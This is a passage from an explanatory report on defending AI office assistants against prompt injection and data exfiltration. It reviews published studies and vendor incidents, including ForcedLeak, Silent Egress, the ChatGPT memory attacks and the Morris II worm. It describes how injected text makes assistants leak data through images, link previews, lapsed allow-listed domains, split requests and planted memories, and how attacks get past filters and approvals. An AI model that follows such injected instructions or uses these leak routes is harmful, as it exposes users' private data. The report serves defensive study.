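| Context minimisation | Software removes the user's request before the model writes its reply | Influence the action chosen before the removal |

Suppose an assistant has to find this month's invoices and send them to the accounts department. Under map-reduce, a separate model reads each file and answers only whether it is an invoice. A malicious file can get itself sent to the accounts department, but it cannot make the assistant collect other files or send them elsewhere.

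Context minimisation is aimed mainly at direct injection, and the other designs mostly at indirect injection. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues recommend combining several designs, because no single one is likely to deal with every kind of attacker.

Brodt and colleagues consider plan-then-execute moderately hard to build and easy to maintain. They add that attackers have got around it with text that takes effect in a later exchange, when the assistant makes a new plan. They rate a separate model for untrusted text as stronger protection, but harder to build and more restrictive for users.

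### Human approval

Where no rule works, the software can ask a person to decide. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues expect that a vigilant user who reviews every outgoing email would stop many attacks, including those that send messages to the wrong recipient. But the user may miss data hidden in a message, and reviewing is much harder through a voice assistant than on a computer screen.

Willison warns that users who face constant requests may also tire and start approving everything, and notes that even the security researcher Troy Hunt fell for a phishing email while jet-lagged. A reviewer who never tires can still miss malicious requests, and the risk grows with each one. If Dana spots 90% of malicious requests and an attacker can cause ten of them, she has a 65% chance of approving at least one. If the software refuses everything after two requests, the chance falls to 19%.

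Aljumaily and colleagues simulated limits on how many approval requests a reviewer receives. Their simulated reviewer caught 90% of unauthorised actions at first, but became less reliable with workload and repeated requests. With no monitor and a model that always obeyed the attacker, the most harmful actions went through in every episode. They still went through in 92.6% of episodes when the reviewer did not tire. With a limit of one approval request per episode, they went through in 17.3% of episodes, and with a limit of two, in 37.4%. The stricter limit also lowered the share of ordinary tasks completed from 99.5% to 95.4%.

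Approval worked better in the simulation when it came after the strictest monitor. Asking a reviewer about only the most dangerous actions added nothing, because the monitor had already blocked them. Asking about less dangerous actions whenever the session was tainted reduced successful attacks from 23.1% to 8.7% of episodes. The reviewer then had to answer 0.57 requests per ordinary task, which is a heavy load for an office assistant. When taint tracking failed completely, harm rose only to the level the monitor allowed by itself.

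Labels can reduce the number of approval requests. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent built on FIDES that knows the security policy and plans its work to avoid breaking it. The agent asks for approval only when an action does not comply, and it needed up to 1.9 times fewer approvals than FIDES on AgentDojo. It can also ask the user to vouch for a piece of data. If an email lists ten jobs, the user can approve the email once instead of approving ten actions.

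Trusting a whole email with one approval saves effort but makes a mistake more serious, because a careless approval also covers any text the user cannot see. The agent therefore does not offer the same shortcut for confidential data. A person has to approve each action that would send a confidential document out, because whether it may be sent depends on who receives it and why.

Neither study tested real reviewers. Kolluri and colleagues counted the requests in tasks the agent completed and assumed that a person would approve them all. The fatigue in the Aljumaily study is also an assumption, so a company cannot use its percentages to predict how its own staff would behave. It is safer not to rely on approval as the only control on a dangerous action.

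### Attacks within the rules

A monitor cannot stop an action that its rules permit, however harmful the content. Examples include the false report in the Aljumaily study and an email to the right recipient that contains a phishing link. Costa and colleagues also describe an injection that makes the quarantined model return an empty summary, so the user never learns what the emails contained.

Data can also leave through a step that is part of the plan. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe a user who asks an assistant to answer an email with the information the sender wants. The plan includes sending the reply, but an injection could make the assistant look up additional private information and hide it in the text. Only limiting what the assistant can look up, or checking who may read the result, would stop this.

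Untrusted text can also determine which branch of a plan runs. If Dana's assistant forwards complaints to her director and answers everything else itself, a stranger can get a message forwarded by making it look like a complaint. Peters-Gill and colleagues do not count this as a hijacked plan, since both actions were already in it. Developers should therefore check that every branch would be acceptable if an outsider chose it.

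### What the restrictions cost

Restrictions do the most harm to tasks in which the assistant has to read something before it can determine what to do. Costa and colleagues put 5% of AgentDojo's office tasks in this group, compared with 44% of its banking tasks and 43% of its Slack tasks. Many of the banking tasks tell the assistant to open a file and follow the instructions in it. FIDES blocks these tasks by design because it cannot distinguish a legitimate instruction in a file from an injected one.

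Fixed plans also go wrong when the data is not what the planner expected. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested CaMeL on industrial maintenance tasks shared among several agents. Sometimes an agent could not find data for the requested machine or dates and returned data for similar ones. The program, written in advance, continued without detecting the substitution. Developers also had to document the format of every tool's results, since the planning model writes its program before seeing any results.

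In those tests, running CaMeL in each agent lowered the share of tasks completed by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Adding protection between agents lowered it by another 3.2 points on average, but by less than one point for these two. Better models seem to write better plans, so the loss from these designs should continue to shrink as models improve.

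An assistant that mainly answers mail may lose less than these averages suggest. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues argue that outsiders' messages should rarely determine which actions such an assistant takes, so fixing the plan in advance should not affect most requests. The results for FIDES are less encouraging, as it completed 59% of office tasks against 75% for an unprotected agent. However, the test used GPT-4o, an old model, and some failures came from the model confusing the names of hidden data. Dana's company could measure its own loss by running a sample of its requests through a restricted assistant and counting the ones it can no longer complete.

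## Controlling the ways data can leave

Even if the stranger's injection works and Dana's assistant drafts a reply containing the 18% discount, the company can still prevent the theft if the draft has no way to reach the stranger. Willison considers outgoing channels by far the easiest of his three conditions to restrict without making an assistant much less useful. A company first has to find all of these channels, including some that don't look like ways to send anything.

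### Outgoing channels and their controls

| Channel | How data leaves | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Link in a reply | The user clicks, and the site receives any data in the address | Remove links that do not come from a trusted source |
| Image in a reply | The browser requests the image automatically | Load images only from permitted sites, or show none |
| Link preview in a messaging app | The app fetches the page to show its title and picture | Switch off previews for the assistant's messages |
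| Web page or search | The request itself carries data | Permit only certain addresses, or use stored copies of pages |
| Email or other message sent by a tool | The recipient reads it | Restrict recipients and block outside images |
| Record or post | An outsider reads it later | Forbid or confirm writing where outsiders can read |

Link previews are easy to miss because the messaging app generates them, not the assistant. The app can request a linked page as soon as the assistant replies, before anyone clicks. PromptArmor, a security company, warns that people who use an assistant through Slack or Telegram may add this way for data to leave without knowing it. Willison (2024) notes that a program that posts to Slack can switch off previews for its own messages.

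A search tool can also send data. In September 2025 a researcher found that the search tool in Notion, a note-taking product, accepted full web addresses as well as search terms. An injection could therefore use the tool to send data to an attacker's site. Willison suggested that Notion stop the tool from accepting addresses.

An agent can leak data even through a message to its own user. In May 2026 researchers reported that Microsoft's Copilot Cowork could email its user without approval. Those emails could contain images from outside sites, so opening an email could send data out, including links that let anyone download the user's files. The exemption from approval did not account for the mail program loading these images when it displays a message. Blocking outside images in the agent's emails would close this channel.

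Tools that write to shared records need similar care, because a comment on a support case may be visible to the customer who opened it. In August 2025, the business software company Salesforce began requiring confirmation before its standard agents create cases, comment on them or change customers' contact details, according to its *Security Advisories*.

### Content, destination and origin

Controls on these channels differ in what they examine. A content check searches the outgoing text for secrets. A destination check examines only where the text is going. An origin check examines where the data came from. CaMeL and FIDES do this using labels.

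A content check that searches Dana's outgoing mail for "18%" would miss "a little under a fifth" and block a harmless email about timber with 18% moisture. A destination check works well for images and web requests, because an office assistant rarely needs to contact an unknown server, but it works badly for replies to strangers. An origin check on the price plan would stop the reply however the assistant worded it.

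Some products check where links came from. Glean, which makes a workplace assistant, lets companies keep a link if a trusted tool returned it, the user supplied it or it leads to a trusted domain. Its software treats links the model invented as untrusted. This check is simpler than labelling all data, because the software only has to compare each address with those it has already recorded.

### The disagreement over content filters

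Researchers have reached apparently opposite conclusions about content checks on a model's output. The strongest result in favour of these checks is in *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (Deep, Emmons and colleagues, 2026), which recorded no leaks in 15,000 attacks. Zhang, Carlini and Ippolito (2023) had argued in *Effective Prompt Extraction from Language Models* that no such filter could be relied on as models became more capable. Rahman and Kim (2026), in *The Framing Gap*, prefer checks on destination or origin.

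| Study | Secret | Attacker | Filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | The system prompt | The user, with about 100 prepared queries | Blocks a reply that shares five consecutive words with the prompt |
| Deep and colleagues | Three codes in the system prompt | The user, represented by a program that revises its attacks | Blocks a reply containing exact text from the prompt |
| Rahman and Kim | A made-up code in an agent's context window | The author of a web page the agent reads | Blocks a tool call that would send the code to an untrusted site |

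Most of the researchers in the April 2026 evaluation work for Swept AI, which sells this kind of testing. Their attacking program tried ten attacks per round for up to 500 rounds. Defences that relied on instructions to the model, text marking or filtering of the user's input all failed between rounds 39 and 277. The output filter did not fail, either alone or combined with the other defences. The paper gives the total as 15,000 attacks, but it describes six runs of 5,000, which would make 30,000.

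However, the researchers also counted leaks by searching for exact text. If the model had disguised a code, its reply would have passed the filter and not been counted as a leak. The attacking program used the same score to decide which attacks to develop, so it was not rewarded for disguising codes. Deep and colleagues acknowledge that their filter and their scoring both miss reworded or encoded leaks. Their count of zero leaks is good evidence that a filter stops verbatim copies, but it is little evidence of how the filter would perform against an attacker who knows how it works.

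Zhang and colleagues tested that situation. Their filter reduced the success of a simple attack to 0% on three models, including GPT-4. They then had models alter the text in ways the attacker could reverse, and counted an attack as successful if it recovered at least 90% of the prompt. Almost no attacks succeeded against the smallest model, which had 7 billion parameters. The average success rate was 35% for a model with 33 billion parameters and 72% for one with 70 billion. These three models came from different families, so size may not explain the whole difference, but a model must be capable enough to alter the text correctly.

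Rahman and Kim found the same weakness in GPT-4o. Disguised leaks succeeded in 56.7% of trials without a filter and 50.0% with one that looked for the exact code. They then made the filter reverse the disguises they had used, and the rate fell to zero. Against three disguises they had not prepared for, the rate was 33.3%, because one got through every time and the other two produced no leaks even without a filter.

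In the same study, an allow-list of destinations stopped every leak, as did a divided design, in which the model that read the web page never held the secret. According to the study, both results largely follow from how the defences work and did not need an experiment to establish. The allow-list also blocks legitimate traffic to any site not on it. The divided design completed nine of ten ordinary tasks, but these were one-step summaries, which suit it.

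The experiments are therefore compatible. An exact-match filter takes few resources and is worth having for secrets with a fixed form, such as passwords, because it catches accidental disclosures and unskilled attacks. It is unreliable for a fact like Dana's discount, because there are many ways to state it. Deep and colleagues also recommend keeping passwords and access codes out of prompts. Software outside the model can use them when a tool runs, so the model never has them to disclose.

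### The Silent Egress experiment

A filter on the visible reply also misses data that leaves by another route. For *Silent Egress*, published in February 2026, four researchers at eBay built an assistant on the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5. The user always asked it to summarise a web page, which the software fetched automatically. The context window contained a secret, and a server recorded any request that carried data to the attacker.

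The researchers placed injections in four parts of the page. They delivered the page directly or through a redirect, and tried to obtain the secret in one request or in pieces. They ran each of the 16 combinations 30 times. Data reached the attacker in 423 of the 480 runs (88.1%), and in 95% of those the assistant's reply showed no sign of the leak. In 120 further runs with harmless pages, the assistant never contacted the attacker's server.

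A separate test compared defences, with 30 runs for each. It used only the version with a single request and the injection in the body of a directly delivered page.

| Defence | Model tried to send the secret | Secret left |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| Warning in the system prompt | 66.7% | 66.7% |
| Marking of outside text | 100% | 100% |
| Warning and marking | 56.7% | 56.7% |
| Allow-list of domains | 100% | 0% |
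| Block on suspicious addresses | 83.3% | 0% |
| Keyword filter on requests | 23.3% | 0% |
| Block on random-looking data | 0% | 0% |
| All of these | 0% | 0% |

The network allow-list gives the clearest result. The model tried to send the secret in all 30 runs, and the allow-list stopped it each time. Blocking suspicious addresses also worked, but an attacker can choose an address that looks ordinary.

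The figures for the two content checks are harder to interpret because the model made far fewer attempts when they were in place, even though both checks act after the model has issued a request. The paper suggests that the model avoids random-looking data when software monitors for it, but does not explain how the model would detect the monitoring. The model made no attempts that the block on random-looking data could have stopped, so the zero recorded for that block is not evidence that it works.

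The experiment favoured the attacker by using one small model with a minimal system prompt and the secret directly in its context window. A current commercial model would probably leak less often. But the injections were simple, and none adapted to the defences. The attacker's domain was also plainly outside the allow-list, so the experiment did not test what happens when an attacker can use a permitted domain.

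### How allow-lists fail

ForcedLeak was a flaw in Agentforce, Salesforce's platform for building AI agents that work with customer records. The company Noma Security reported it to Salesforce on 28 July 2025. An outsider could put an injection into a web form for sales enquiries. When an employee later asked the agent about the enquiry, the agent would follow the injection, look up other customers' details and leak them through an image in its reply, as in EchoLeak.

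Salesforce had a content security policy to prevent this, and the browser enforced it. But the policy still permitted a domain whose registration had lapsed. The researchers bought the domain for $5, according to The Hacker News (2025), and the browser then treated their server as a trusted Salesforce site. According to Salesforce Ben, a news site for Salesforce users, Noma said the theft "would have been impossible" without getting past the policy.

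Salesforce regained the domain and corrected its policy. It then added a mechanism to stop the agent from generating links to untrusted domains (Willison, 2025). From 8 September 2025, Salesforce enforced a list of trusted addresses for its agents. Administrators had to add every outside domain their agents needed or risk interruptions, according to TechNadu's *Salesforce to Enforce Trusted URLs for Agentforce and Einstein AI*. An allow-list therefore needs both additions and removals, because a missing entry stops legitimate work and an outdated one can let data out.

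A permitted domain can be dangerous even when its owner has not changed. In January 2026, PromptArmor showed that Claude Cowork, Anthropic's office agent, could leak files through Anthropic's own service, which was on its list of permitted domains. The service stores files for any customer, including an attacker, and the list restricted the domain but not whose account would receive the files. In November 2025, PromptArmor had found that the default list for the browser tool in Google's programming product Antigravity included a site where anyone can record incoming requests. Google listed this kind of data theft as a known issue it was working to fix.

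EchoLeak's last steps relied on a permitted site that fetched outside addresses on request. Redirects create a similar problem because a link to a trusted site can lead somewhere else. Before permitting a domain, a company should check whether outsiders can receive data there or make the site forward it. It should then regularly confirm that the domain's registration is current and that the assistant still needs access to the domain.

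A list of trusted sites is too restrictive for general web browsing. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) describes checking the complete address instead. OpenAI runs a program that explores the public web without access to anyone's conversations and records the addresses it finds. ChatGPT may automatically load an address from this record, because an address that existed independently of the conversation is unlikely to contain the user's data. If the address is not in the record, the software directs the agent to try another site or warns the user.

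The warning is the weaker part of this control. In an Anthropic study that Willison describes, only 13.6% of 1,053 paid testers refused a clearly dangerous command when asked to approve it.

The check also protects only the products that use it. The security researcher Johann Rehberger notes in Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper* that an earlier version was missing from ChatGPT's macOS and iOS apps. By March 2026, OpenAI was applying the same mechanism to page visits and bookmarks in its Atlas browser and to searches in its Deep Research tool.

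### Small disclosures that add up

An address that contains no private data can still reveal some, because the choice of address carries information. If an agent can visit any of 32 public pages and an attacker can see which one it chose, a single visit can reveal five bits, enough to identify a whole-number discount between 1% and 32%. A random password of 20 letters and digits contains about 119 bits and would take at least 24 such visits to leak.

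In July 2026, Willison described a leak of this kind that worked against Claude. Anthropic allowed Claude's web tool to open only addresses that the user had typed or Claude's search tool had returned, with an exception for links on pages the web tool had already opened. The researcher Ayush Paul used the exception to obtain a user's name, home city and employer through a series of small disclosures, with each request complying with the rule. Anthropic fixed this by removing the exception.

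Rehberger proposes that software prevent an agent from visiting the same address twice in a session, or reuse a stored copy so that a second visit sends no request. He expects small leaks to remain possible. *Silent Egress* recommends examining requests together and limiting how many an agent can make in a session. In the example above, a limit of five visits would protect the password but not the discount. To protect short secrets, the company has to stop the attacker from seeing the requests or keep the secrets away from the agent.

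Splitting a secret across requests also defeats filters that examine one request at a time. In the eBay experiment, sensitive data appeared in the first request in 96.7% of runs when the attacker sought the whole secret at once, and in 26.3% when the attacker sought it in pieces. Split attacks leaked some data in 77% of runs, compared with 99% for attacks that sought the whole secret at once. Rahman and Kim point out that an allow-list blocks requests to unapproved destinations no matter how little data each request carries, though they did not test split leaks.

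### Lockdown Mode

Lockdown Mode, a ChatGPT setting, closes many outgoing channels at once. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) calls it deterministic because it disables tools outright. OpenAI launched it in February 2026 for its enterprise, education, healthcare and teachers' plans, and extended it in June to personal and self-managed Business accounts.

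According to OpenAI's help page *Lockdown Mode*, ChatGPT can browse only stored copies of web pages when the setting is on. No live request leaves OpenAI's network, so an attacker's server has nothing to record. ChatGPT may not display images in ordinary replies, and it cannot download files for analysis. The setting also turns off Deep Research and Agent Mode, and prevents code made in Canvas, ChatGPT's editing workspace, from using the network.

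Users can still upload files, generate images, share conversations and use the assistant's memory. An injection in an uploaded file or a stored page can still make an answer wrong. The setting doesn't affect network access in Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. On eligible personal and self-managed Business accounts, users turn it on in their security settings and can turn it off for a single chat. In workspaces that an organisation manages, an administrator assigns it to people through a role.

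For connected apps on personal accounts, Lockdown Mode blocks live access to outside services and actions that change data when these conflict with its protections. In managed workspaces it does not automatically disable every app, so administrators have to choose which apps and actions to allow. OpenAI advises against any action in an untrusted app, and against writing through a trusted app if outsiders might see the result. It sees less risk of data leaving through reads from a trusted app, although those reads can supply the data an attacker wants.

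If Dana's company used ChatGPT in a managed workspace, turning on Lockdown Mode might not stop her assistant from emailing the stranger. An administrator would also have to block the assistant from sending mail or restrict whom it can email. The mode would protect her better while she analysed the price plan, because that task requires no contact with outsiders.

OpenAI does not guarantee that Lockdown Mode will stop every leak. The bypass that researchers disclosed in November shows that software that enforces a fixed rule can have flaws. Willison welcomed the mode because its restrictions do not depend on a model's judgement, but he inferred from its existence that ChatGPT's default settings do not robustly protect against a determined attacker.

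### Canary tokens

A canary token is a marker planted among real data so that its appearance elsewhere reveals a leak. The made-up code in Rahman and Kim's experiment was a canary token with no legitimate use in the agent's task, so its presence in an outgoing request unambiguously showed that data was leaving.

Dana's company could add a fictional customer to its contact list, with an email address that it uses nowhere else. A message to that address from outside would suggest that someone had obtained the list, even if the data had been disguised or had left through a channel the company had overlooked. The company could also have its software search outgoing requests for the address and raise an alarm immediately, but like other content checks, this search would miss a disguised copy.

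A token must not give access to anything real, and the company has to keep it out of ordinary mailings to avoid false alarms. A token detects only thefts that include it. A thief who asks for one discount would not take the fictional customer's record, so the company would need tokens in the price plan as well. By the time someone uses a stolen token, the real data beside it has probably left too.

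## Preventing a leak from persisting or spreading

Dana's assistant leaked one figure in one reply. But if the stranger's instruction stays somewhere the assistant will read again, the assistant can leak more data later without the stranger sending another email, including data that did not exist when the first email arrived.

Brodt and colleagues call persistence retrieval-dependent when the injected text is stored in a mailbox, document or calendar and takes effect only when a search returns it. They call it retrieval-independent when the text is stored in the assistant's own memory. Of the 36 cases in their survey, nine were retrieval-dependent and six were retrieval-independent.

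The stranger's email is still in Dana's mailbox. The assistant may retrieve it when she asks about delivery times, but probably not when she asks for help with an employment contract. An instruction saved in its memory would be present in both conversations, so writing to memory needs stricter controls than receiving mail.

### ChatGPT's memory

In May 2024 Johann Rehberger reported to OpenAI that a website could make ChatGPT save false memories. OpenAI closed the report as a model safety issue, not a security concern. In June he sent a demonstration in which a saved instruction made ChatGPT's macOS app send an attacker everything the user typed and every reply. Because the instruction was saved in memory, the leak continued in new chats.

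According to Embrace The Red's *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)*, OpenAI fixed the ChatGPT macOS app in September 2024 by closing the channel that sent data out. OpenAI already had a check on web addresses, but the macOS app lacked it. Rehberger pointed out that a website or document could still write to memory after the fix, so anyone who found another outgoing channel could have started another persistent leak.

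OpenAI later restricted ChatGPT's memory. According to Radware's *ZombieAgent*, by 2025 ChatGPT could not use its memory in a chat after using connected apps such as Gmail, and it could not open an attacker's web addresses from memory. But files that users shared could still change the memory, and Radware researcher Zvika Babo used this gap to plant lasting instructions. Babo reported the flaw on 26 September 2025, and OpenAI fixed it on 16 December.

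Microsoft Copilot has also had memory flaws. OECD's *Microsoft Copilot Vulnerability Exposed Sensitive Data via AI Prompt Injection* (2026) lists one that Varonis found and Microsoft patched in August 2026.

Companies already try to plant memories in AI assistants for advertising. Microsoft (2026) examined links in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 different prompts, from 31 real businesses, written to make assistants remember a business as a trusted source. Most of the prompts were behind buttons offering to summarise a page. Microsoft traced the practice to freely available tools made for the purpose, which make it easy enough for marketing departments to attempt. None of this was data theft, and Microsoft did not measure how many attempts changed an assistant's memory.

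### Remote control through fetched instructions

In the survey's two cases of remote control through the model itself, the assistant repeatedly fetched new instructions from the attacker.

Rehberger demonstrated one of them on ChatGPT in 2024, and saved memory again persisted. According to Embrace The Red's *AI Domination*, he reported this to OpenAI in early October. He recommended that ChatGPT ask the user before saving a memory and stop making automatic tool calls once untrusted data is in the chat. He also asked OpenAI to strengthen its check on web addresses, which he had bypassed. His account does not mention a fix.

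Varonis found the other case in Copilot Personal, Microsoft's consumer assistant. Varonis' *Reprompt* (2026) explains that after the user clicked one link, the attacker could keep control even when the user closed the chat, because the user's signed-in session stayed valid. Varonis reported the flaw in August 2025, and Microsoft had patched it by 13 January 2026, according to Windows Central (2026). The flaw did not affect Microsoft 365 Copilot, the business version. Copilot's safeguard against leaks had covered only the first web request, so Varonis advises vendors to apply such safeguards to repeated and follow-up requests too.

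Ending the session would stop the Copilot attack, but the ChatGPT instruction is saved in memory and would remain until that memory is deleted. In both cases, preventing the assistant from loading live content from unapproved sites would cut off new instructions.

### Spread to other users and agents

An injection spreads when one assistant's output becomes another's input. If Dana's assistant copied the stranger's instruction into a reply to a colleague, the colleague's assistant might read and follow it. A shared database or a message between two agents can also carry the instruction.

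In *Here Comes The AI Worm*, Cohen, Bitton and Nassi (2024) demonstrated this kind of spread between email assistants with an attack they named Morris II, after a 1988 computer worm. They built the assistants themselves and filled them with real emails from the bankrupt energy company Enron. Each simulated employee had a separate, searchable store of mail. The malicious email stayed in that store, and the assistant could retrieve it when writing later messages.

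When the assistants had 20 emails in the context window, the attack was expected to reach a new user about once every five emails sent or received. The researchers also passed the injected text through a chain of 20 assistants. It kept copying itself and collecting private data in more than 90% of trials until the eleventh step, and in 40% to 80% by the twentieth. This test assumed every assistant retrieved the email, so the rates would be lower in ordinary use.

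Some of the stolen data was wrong. When the attack collected email addresses, the error rate rose from 26% with 10 emails in the context window to 37% with 100, partly because the model invented addresses from people's names. *Here Comes the AI Worm* (Cohen, 2025), the conference version of the study, reports that each affected assistant reached 20 others within one to three days.

These were laboratory results with models from 2024, and newer models may resist the injection more often. The researchers did not attack a commercial product, so there was no vendor fix. They proposed a detector for copied text instead.

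### What the controls cost

Brodt and colleagues rate four of the relevant controls by their effect on users and the work they require.

| Control | Disruption to users | Effort to build | Effort to maintain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmation before a memory is saved | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Regular resets | High | High | Low |
| Scanning stored documents | Low | Medium | High |
| Detecting copied text | Low | Low | High |

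**Confirmation** works only if the user can judge the request, so the software should show the exact text it is about to save and where the text came from. Frequent requests will also train people to click "yes". A company can avoid this by blocking all memory writes once a session contains untrusted text, as with taint tracking, but users would then have to save their preferences in a separate chat. Radware's finding shows that this rule must cover every source of untrusted text, including files the user supplies.

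**Visible and erasable memory** lets a user find and delete an instruction that got past the other controls. In Microsoft 365 Copilot, users can view saved memories, delete them one by one or turn the feature off. ChatGPT also offers temporary chats that do not use memory. The main drawback is that checking memories takes the user's time. Microsoft warns that people may not know how to check, and an entry naming a "trusted supplier" may look like something the user once asked for. Turning memory off removes the risk, but the user loses the convenience of saved memories.

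**Resetting sessions** limits how long an injection can act but does not prevent the first leak. Brodt and colleagues rate a design that repeatedly replaces the running software and changes its storage keys, which makes it expensive to build. A more modest measure, ending the session when the user closes the chat, would probably have shortened the Copilot attack. Resets make users lose unfinished work and explain their task again. If long-term memory survives the reset, an injected instruction saved there will come straight back.

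A filter can **scan documents** before the software stores them, when a search returns them, or across the whole store at intervals. Repeated scans help because an updated filter may find text that an older one missed. However, the filter needs constant updating and has the same weaknesses as the classifiers that inspect incoming mail. If the software removes every document the filter flags, employees may also lose legitimate ones.

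A company can store less data. Cohen and colleagues suggest keeping only mail from known senders, or only messages the user has sent or replied to. The assistant then has less information, so its answers may be worse. The rule about replies would also fail in Dana's case, because her assistant answered the stranger automatically. The software would have to count only replies that Dana wrote or approved.

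**Separating users' stores** keeps a planted memory from reaching everyone who uses the same assistant. If Dana's sales team shared one memory, an instruction planted through her mailbox would affect all of them. But with separate memories, each assistant has to learn the team's preferences itself, and the company has more stores to search after an incident. Separation also does not stop an attack from spreading by email, as it did in the Morris II experiment even though the employees had separate stores.

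### Detecting replies that copy their input

An injection can spread as Morris II did only if the assistant's output contains much of the malicious email. Cohen and colleagues built a detector that compares each draft with the emails the assistant had read. It measures the overlap in three ways, and a small classifier uses the highest scores to decide whether to warn the user before the draft is sent. The detector adds little delay because it does not need another call to a language model.

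The study's main result is that the detector caught every copy with a false alarm rate of 1.5%, or about one in 66 emails the assistant wrote. Its results were much less consistent on material that differed from the training data. The table gives two detector settings, the default threshold and one chosen to catch every copy in that test.

| Test material | Copies caught, default | False alarms, default | False alarms when catching every copy |
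|---|---|---|---|
| Similar to the training data | 100% | 2.8% | 1.5% |
| New aim: change the writing style | 100% | 1.2% | 0.6% |
| New aim: phishing | 99.3% | 1.3% | 82.2% |
| New aim: advertising | 99.9% | 1.6% | 87.7% |
| New jailbreaks | 98.8% | 2.6% | 48.6% |
| Emails from another organisation | 93.6% | 12.3% | 86.4% |

Cohen and colleagues call the detector robust to unfamiliar attacks. Most of the default results support this, but catching the last few copies can require flagging most legitimate drafts. The result for another organisation's emails matters most to a buyer. If assistants at Dana's company wrote 1,000 emails a day, a 12.3% false alarm rate would mean 123 needless warnings a day. The company could reduce that number by training the detector on its own mail.

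The researchers did not test the detector against adaptive attackers and acknowledge that it may be vulnerable to them. It also detects only copying, so the stranger's theft of the discount would not have triggered it, because the reply contained a figure from the price plan and did not repeat the injected instruction.

### Cleaning up after an incident

After an ordinary account theft, responders change the password and end the intruder's sessions. Neither step removes an injected instruction from a mailbox or an assistant's memory.

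Responders should first suspend the assistant's outgoing channels so that it cannot leak more data while they work. Before deleting anything, they should save a copy of the injected text and the assistant's memory as evidence. Copies of the text may be in places such as forwarded messages, replies that quote it, shared folders and the search index built from them. If responders delete only the original email, a later search could still return the other copies.

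Responders also have to review the memory of every assistant that read the text. ChatGPT can edit and delete memories as well as add them, so looking for new entries is not enough. Radware showed that an attacker could alter a user's stored medical history, which could lead to harmful advice. Responders should compare the memory with an earlier copy if they have one. Otherwise, clearing it completely is safer, although the user will also lose legitimate preferences.

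Responders next need to trace which sessions read the text. Microsoft's audit log for Copilot lists the files, emails and other items that Copilot accessed for each request, so responders can search for the malicious email and then examine what else Copilot opened in the same sessions. Those items show which data the injection could have reached, but not which data leaked.

The log also records whether Microsoft's software detected an injection in an item. Responders should not rely on this field alone, because an email that got past the detector will not be flagged. TechInformed reports that the audit log does not contain the full text of prompts and replies. Microsoft's guide to investigating AI incidents directs responders to separate tools for that text and for the contents of memory. A company should check before an incident that it has access to these tools.

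Tracing a memory entry is harder because the software may have loaded it into every session since the assistant saved it. Responders have to treat all of those sessions as exposed, so they need to know when the entry was saved. For planted links, Microsoft provides searches that find suspicious addresses in email and chat messages and identify who clicked them. These searches cover at most 30 days of raw data, but a saved memory can last much longer, so responders still need to inspect the memory itself even if the searches find nothing.

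Finally, responders should check what the affected assistants sent or wrote into shared records. If any of it contains the injected text, they need to warn the recipients and repeat the search in their mailboxes. They should end all affected sessions and turn the assistants back on only after removing every copy they can find. Otherwise, an assistant that can still read a copy could save the instruction to its memory again.

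## Measuring how many attacks get through every stage

Most of the tests described so far measured one control at a time. A company like Dana's would use several, and it needs to know how often an attack gets past all of them. It can't rely on multiplying the success rates from separate tests, because in one large public experiment this method gives one answer almost three times too high and another almost four times too low.

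### The LLMail-Inject challenge

*LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest in which 839 participants made 461,640 attempts to take over a simulated email assistant. Microsoft ran the contest in two phases between December 2024 and April 2025.

A participant wrote an email, and the contest software placed it in a mailbox among harmless ones. A simulated user then made a fixed request. The assistant had a tool for sending email, but the user never asked it to send any. An attack succeeded only if it met all of these conditions:

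- the software retrieved the participant's email and placed it in the context window;
- no detector flagged the email;
- the model called the email tool;
- the call contained the right recipient and the right text.

The contest had four levels.

| Level | User's request | Emails in the context window | Attacker's goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Summarise recent mail | 2, always including the attacker's | Send a set word to a set address |
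| 2 | Summarise recent mail | 10, always including the attacker's | Same |
| 3 | Answer a question about a project | The 10 most relevant | Same |
| 4 | Answer a question about a budget | The 10 most relevant | Send a profit forecast found in another email |

Only level 4 involved stealing data. It resembles Dana's case because the attacker had to make the assistant find a figure and send it out.

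Participants faced five defence settings: spotlighting, Microsoft's classifier Prompt Shield, TaskTracker, a language model acting as judge, and all four together. The assistant ran on either Phi-3-medium, a small open-weight model, or OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini. Four levels, five defence settings and two models made 40 combinations.

The participants were adaptive attackers. They knew how the defences worked, learned after each attempt which conditions it had met, and faced no penalty for failing. They did not know the system prompt, the exact markers used in spotlighting or the name of the email tool, and they never saw the assistant's replies.

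### Attempts that passed each stage

The first phase lasted eight weeks. The table shows how many attempts were left after each stage. The paper gives the rounded counts, but not the percentages or the calculations below.

| Stage | Attempts left | Share of the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Submitted | 371,000 | |
| Retrieved | 362,000 | 97.6% |
| Not detected | 180,000 | 49.7% |
| Email tool called | 7,200 | 4.0% |
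| Right recipient | 6,100 | 84.7% |
| Right text | 3,000 | 49.2% |

About 0.8% of the attempts succeeded completely. Multiplying the percentages in the last column gives the same result, because each one covers only attempts that had passed every earlier stage.

A company that tested its detector and its model separately would know only that about half of the attempts escaped detection and that the model called the email tool in 11.3% of all attempts, detected or not. Multiplying these rates predicts that 5.6% of attempts would both escape detection and trigger the tool, but the actual figure was 2.0%.

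The prediction is too high because the model called the tool less often in undetected attempts (4.0%) than in detected ones (18.6%). Abdelnabi and colleagues see this as a trade-off for the attacker, since the emails that worked best on the model were also easier to detect. The detectors flagged about half of all attempts, but 88% of those that would otherwise have met every condition.

The trade-off may be smaller than it appears, because these counts combine all 40 settings. Spotlighting has no detector, so every attempt where it was the only defence counted as undetected. Phi-3 almost never called the tool when spotlighting was on and the context window was long, which lowers the rate for undetected attempts whether or not there is a trade-off. The researchers found the same pattern for each level and model separately, but those counts still combine the defences.

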